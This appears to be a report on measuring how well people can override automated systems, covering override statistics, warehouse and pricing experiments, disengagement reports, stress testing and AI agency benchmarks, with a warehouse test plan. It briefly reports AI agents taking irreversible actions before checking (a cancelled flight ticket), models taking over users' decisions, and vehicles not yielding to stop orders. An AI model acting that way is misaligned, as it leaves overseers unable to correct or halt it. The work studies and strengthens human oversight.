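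The clause on automation bias has a similar gap. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider could use a training course to warn operators against trusting the AI too much, but the warning would do little good if their employer then gave them 60 proposals an hour to review. Testing whether operators catch deliberately planted mistakes would be a better safeguard than a warning.

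Article 14 also protects an overseer's power to override the system, but not a customer's. If a European utility locked its customers' thermostats during a heatwave, its control-room staff might have a legal right to a stop button, but the customers would have to rely on their contracts or other laws.

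## Measuring how well overrides are handled

A law can require a stop button, but only measurement can show whether operators press it at the right moments and what happens when they do. Firms can most easily measure how often people override the system, but that figure alone is often misleading.

### Six measures

Suppose a warehouse controller makes 1,000 recommendations in a week, and 50 of them are bad. The supervisor overrides 40 of the bad ones and 60 of the good ones. These counts give three measures:

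- The override rate is the share of recommendations she overrides: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- The share of bad recommendations caught is 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- The share of overrides that were needed is 40 out of 100, or 40%.

Most of her overrides are mistakes, but they may still be worth keeping. If a bad recommendation that goes ahead loses 20 points and a needless override loses 1, her overrides save 800 points and lose 60, a net gain of 740. If both kinds of mistake lose 1 point, she saves 40 and loses 60, so the firm would be 20 points better off without her overrides. In general, overrides are worth keeping when

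s × B > (1 − s) × N

where s is the share that were needed, B is the loss from a bad recommendation and N is the loss from a needless override. When B is 20 times N, overrides pay as long as more than one in 21 is needed.

The other three measures concern how the system responds. Time to yield is the time from the person's action until the system stops following its own plan. It has to be measured from the action, because if it were measured from when the software registered the order, a police officer's raised hand that a driverless taxi never recognised would not count. The average can also hide the worst cases. If a robot stops within half a second 99 times out of 100 but takes a minute once, the average is at most 1.1 seconds, yet at 1.5 metres per second the robot travels 90 metres in that minute.

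Harm during the handover is everything lost between the override and the moment the person has the situation under control, such as time that robots spend queueing. If each of the supervisor's 100 overrides loses another 3 points this way, her net gain falls from 740 to 440, and a loss of 7.4 points per override would reduce it to zero.

Wrongful refusals are needed overrides that the system blocks. Suppose 40 of the supervisor's 100 overrides are needed, and the controller blocks 10 overrides, including 4 of the needed ones. Most of its refusals are correct, but the 6 correct ones save a total of 6 points, while the 4 wrongful ones lose 80. Its wrongful refusal rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%.

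### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose the supervisor's override rate falls from 10% to 5% over a year. The software may have improved, or she may be paying less attention.

| | Last year | Better software | Less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Bad ones overridden | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Good ones overridden | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
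| Share of overrides needed | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of bad ones caught | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Points lost to mistakes | 260 | 130 | 630 |

The override rate and the share of overrides that were needed are the same in both cases. The share of bad recommendations caught differs, but it is harder to measure because somebody has to find the bad recommendations that nobody overrode.

A high override rate is ambiguous too. Households may override a utility's thermostat changes because they are uncomfortable, even though the software did what the grid needed.

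The records can also miss overrides. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes managers using "loopholes" to add staff hours that Amazon's software had not recommended. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), internal documents mention hours hidden through manual changes to time records. Amazon says such problems were neither widespread nor persistent. But if Amazon blocked open overrides, the recorded override rate would fall even if managers switched to workarounds.

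### The missing comparison

To know whether an override was needed, the firm has to know what would have happened without it. Nobody observes this counterfactual. When the supervisor sends robots down a different aisle, she never finds out whether the first aisle would have jammed.

Even an obvious error doesn't prove that someone had to step in. Duan, Jia and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors that AI agents made during computer and web tasks. Agents sometimes recovered by carrying on. A person who stepped in just before such a recovery would have thought she had saved the task. The researchers propose predicting after an error whether the agent will recover, and intervening mainly when it probably won't.

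One of the Amazon documents that IT之家 describes argues that the company cannot really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. The argument has some merit, because if managers override the software mainly where it is about to fail, the recommendations they leave alone will make it look more accurate than it is. But if the company enforces every recommendation, it cannot compare the software's results with how the managers would have done.

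Amazon came close to this at one warehouse in the spring of 2019. BloombergQuint reports that executives told managers there to rely on AutoFlow, a program that recommended where to put staff, and to step in only if they saw something go wrong. Shobe, who managed the shipping department, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He thought his team could do better than the software. Letting the software run revealed its mistakes, but it could not show whether his team would have done better, and the warehouse had to deal with the consequences.

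Simulation replay estimates the counterfactual more cheaply. The firm reruns the same day in a simulator without the override and compares the results. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) does this for travel advice, comparing each simulated traveller's trips with and without recommendations. A standard recommender helped 43.8% of travellers and harmed 39.7%. Holding back advice when its benefit was uncertain reduced the share harmed to about 31%. An average over all travellers would have hidden most of this harm.

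Replay is most convincing where the rest of the system follows known physics. Engineers can calculate how power would have flowed if a grid operator had left a switch closed. People are harder to replay, because they would have reacted to the change. Rahmani and colleagues criticise popular traffic simulators for moving other road users by simple rules or along recorded paths. If a replay removes a worker's order to stop a robot, for example, a picker following a recorded path may walk straight through the robot.

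A firm can also compare operators. Suppose two supervisors handle similar shifts, with 50 bad recommendations in every 1,000. One overrides 150 recommendations and the firm loses 310 points to mistakes. The other overrides 50 and the firm loses 630. The 100 extra overrides seem to have saved 320 points. This comparison works only if the rota doesn't give one supervisor harder shifts and the two don't differ in other ways that affect the losses. It also doesn't show which of the extra overrides were good.

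### Experiments with packers and prices

Assigning cases to treatments at random deals with these differences. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports a randomized packing experiment at Alibaba that ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages.

The researchers trained a model to identify packages that a worker would probably move to a larger box. The new algorithm changed the instructions for those packages in advance. The researchers randomly assigned each order to the new algorithm or the old one, so the two groups should have contained similar goods.

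In the published results, the new algorithm prevented 5.7 switches to a larger box per 100 targeted packages and cut the average packing time for those packages by 4.5%. If the whole saving came from the prevented switches, each one saved nearly 80% of the average packing time. That is possible if workers often fill one box, find it too small and start again. The new instructions may also have made other packages quicker to pack.

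The experiment is strong evidence that the new algorithm worked better, but packers were free to depart from both of the algorithms it compared, so it cannot show how many of their switches were needed. The override rate fell because the new algorithm's instructions were closer to what packers would have done anyway. Blocking the larger boxes would have reduced the rate further, but it would have affected the packers very differently.

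Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested overrides more directly at the online retailer Zalando, where managers replaced about 7% of the algorithm's daily prices. For 15 days, the company secretly blocked managers' price changes on a random selection of products. This first trial included only the half of the changes that the company's own forecasts rated worst for profit. Blocking them raised profit by 237%, although from a low base, since some of the products would otherwise have lost money. It also cut revenue by 60%, so a company that cared more about revenue would have judged the same overrides a success.

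A second trial covered about 650,000 products and blocked all of the managers' price changes in the treatment group. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit showed no clear change overall. Blocking the changes with the better forecasts reduced profit, while blocking the rest seemed to raise it, though that increase could have been chance.

No firm should randomly disable an emergency stop, and even for minor decisions such as setting a price, people have reason to object if their employer secretly cancels their choices. A gentler design is to pick half of the overrides at random and ask the person to confirm them, which leaves the final decision with that person. Suppose 1,000 overrides get this question, people withdraw 200 of them, and the group scores 100 points more in total than the 1,000 that got no question. The withdrawn overrides would then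 have lost half a point each on average, provided that the question itself did no harm. This estimate covers only overrides that people are willing to withdraw when asked.

### California's disengagement reports

The best-known public record of overrides is probably California's. Since 2014, companies testing automated cars there have had to report each "disengagement", when a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) puts the latest year's testing at more than 9 million miles. The companies' reports describe the location and circumstances of disengagements, which can help an engineer understand a particular failure.

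Disengagement reports are much less useful for deciding which company's cars are safer, and the DMV warns that it did not design them for such comparisons. Suppose one company reports 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles and another reports 50. The second company may have worse software, but it may also test on harder streets or have safety drivers who take over sooner. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make testing more dangerous.

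The reports also exclude simulation, private roads and tests in other states. Companies don't have to report disengagements when they operate under a deployment permit, so the reports cover less of a service as it moves beyond testing. The reports count only overrides by the safety driver, so they don't show which mistakes the driver missed or what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened.

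Before adopting its rules in April, the California DMV proposed replacing disengagements with other measures, including police notices of traffic violations, system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking. Braking would count as hard if the car slowed by at least 3 m/s while decelerating at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph.

These measures are better because most of them don't depend on a safety driver's decision to intervene. They still need interpretation, because hard braking for a child and for a plastic bag would count equally. A car that rolled slowly past an officer's raised hand might not be recorded unless the police sent a notice. Like Waymo's June recall filing, the measures also leave out the orders that cars followed correctly.

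### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing uses software to search for the most likely way a system could fail. This is useful because waiting for rare failures is slow and dangerous, and simulating ordinary days at random may never produce one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

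The search controls things that the system cannot, such as how each pilot was going to fly before receiving an advisory. In each simulated second it picks a set of these disturbances, and ACAS X responds. The search scores a whole run by adding up

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

where each p measures how likely that second's disturbances were. It adds a bonus if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and otherwise subtracts their closest distance. The distance guides the search towards a near miss. The logarithms then favour the most ordinary route to one. Two disturbances with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, score −2.3 together, while two with probabilities of 0.1 score −4.6.

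The search builds a tree of possible runs and explores the promising branches more often. It doesn't require access to the internal workings of ACAS X. The simulator draws all its random events from numbered seeds, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds, then continue with different ones.

Lee and colleagues searched for near misses and found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. These are not accident rates, because the search was designed to produce near misses and most of the scenarios were extremely unlikely. Random simulation with the same computing time found no near misses.

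Several failures involved the pilot's delay. In one, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb while his aircraft was above the other. The two aircraft crossed in height before he responded, so his climb took him towards the other aircraft from below. The system reversed its advice, but he responded to the reversal too late. In other runs, pilots first moved against the advisory and complied afterwards. ACAS X handled most of these, and near misses usually occurred only when the pilot manoeuvred very aggressively in the wrong direction.

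The search exposed a coordination flaw in cases with three aircraft. The systems exchange messages in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages. They were then told to keep the same rate of climb, which created no vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

The method can also compare two versions of a system by searching for situations where one fails and the other doesn't. In 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 runs in which only ACAS X had a near miss and 39 in which only the older TCAS did. The examples are more useful than the totals because engineers can replay each one. ACAS X sometimes did worse because it waited longer before alerting, which is also how it avoids needless alerts.

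The search could not change how pilots responded to advisories, which is an important limit. Every pilot started to comply after exactly five seconds, or three for later advisories, and then complied perfectly. Real pilots are often slower or less exact, as the Boston figures suggest. A natural extension would be to let the search choose the delay. A delay with a probability of 11%, for example, would lower a run's score by only 2.2, so the search would readily use such delays and might find much more ordinary ways to fail. But the search can only find behaviour that its designers allow, so if they build a model in which nobody ever ignores an instruction, it will never test what happens when somebody does.

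### Testing whether AI leaves decisions to people

Language models are starting to explain plans and carry out tasks for operators, so how they interact with people matters as well as their accuracy. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency, a person's capacity to shape their future through their actions. One model wrote 500 tests for each behaviour, and another scored the responses.

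In one set of tests, a user asked the model to make an important decision for her, such as whether to leave a job, and said she would act on its answer. Models lost points for taking over the decision. They typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. The average score was 39.2%, ranging from 17.8% for xAI's models to 59.5% for Anthropic's. Another set tested whether models accepted a user's unusual priorities instead of steering her towards conventional ones. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on this, with 25.1%, so a single agency score would hide an important weakness.

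These scores should be read cautiously because the automated scorer agreed only moderately with the average human rating, although individual raters agreed with one another even less. The models are also more than a year old, and each test consisted of a single message. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers against trying to maximise the scores. That seems wise for infrastructure, where an operator who asks which line to reconnect needs a recommendation, and a tool that always told her to decide for herself wouldn't provide one. The test about unusual priorities is more relevant to infrastructure, because operators also have unusual priorities, such as the Dutch preference for simple switching arrangements.

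In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used longer conversations and a broader set of measures. They ran ten leading models through 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests for benefits and avoided harm in 53.1% of tests for harms. The automated judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, so small differences between models may mean little. The measures range from learning to physical safety, and the overall figures don't show how models would treat an operator's decision.

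Agents that can act need different tests. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 leading models recognise when they should not act, and concluded that the problem remains unsolved. In one failure, an agent rebooking a flight cancelled the old ticket before discovering that no suitable replacement existed. A grid assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it opened a switch before checking the alternative, and an operator's veto might then come too late. Other tests, such as Zou, Miao and colleagues' *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), measure how well agents accept interruptions and changed instructions partway through a task.

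### A test plan for a warehouse controller

None of these tests covers a complete coordinating system with people around it. The following plan is for a controller that moves 200 robots among human pickers. Its pass marks are suggestions, and a firm should adjust them to its own hazards before testing.

| Scenario | What people do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A worker enters an aisle without warning | Walks, runs, stops or turns back | In 300 trials, no robot keeps moving within the required distance |
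| Two people give conflicting orders | One presses stop while the other tells the robots to continue | The robots stop within half a second in all 300 trials |
| The supervisor changes the plan | Knows about a spill, types the wrong aisle or wants shorter walks for pickers | The controller shows the expected loss, and follows 99% of confirmed orders within two seconds |
| Testers plant a bad recommendation | The supervisor is rested, busy or near the end of a shift | She catches at least 80% in each condition |
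| A picker refuses a route | Gives a reason or gives none | A manager receives the refusal within a minute |
| The software fails | The supervisor takes over after a quiet week | No collisions, and deliveries recover to 80% of normal within ten minutes |

If the failure rate were 1%, 300 independent trials would produce no failures only about 5% of the time, so a run with no failures is fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. To show that it is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 trials, most of which would have to be simulated.

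Testing should begin in simulation, using a stress search that varies when people move and how slowly they respond to find the worst cases. Trained staff can then repeat those cases on a closed floor, using dummies wherever a robot might hit someone. In the working warehouse, the firm should experiment only with minor decisions, by asking supervisors to confirm a random selection of their overrides. Workers should know about the trial. Observers or video should provide the times, since the controller's records will omit any order it failed to recognise.

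The firm should not set a pass mark for the override rate, because managers could meet it by discouraging people from objecting. It should record the rate alongside walking distance, injuries and complaints, and investigate sudden changes. It should treat the supervisor's score on planted errors as a measure of the job's design as well as her attention, particularly if she does well when rested and badly when busy.

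Strong results on other measures should not make up for a failed stop test. If a robot keeps moving after a stop order, the firm should delay the release even if deliveries have risen by 10%. It should also repeat the stop tests after every software update, since Waymo's school-bus failures followed an update meant to change something else.
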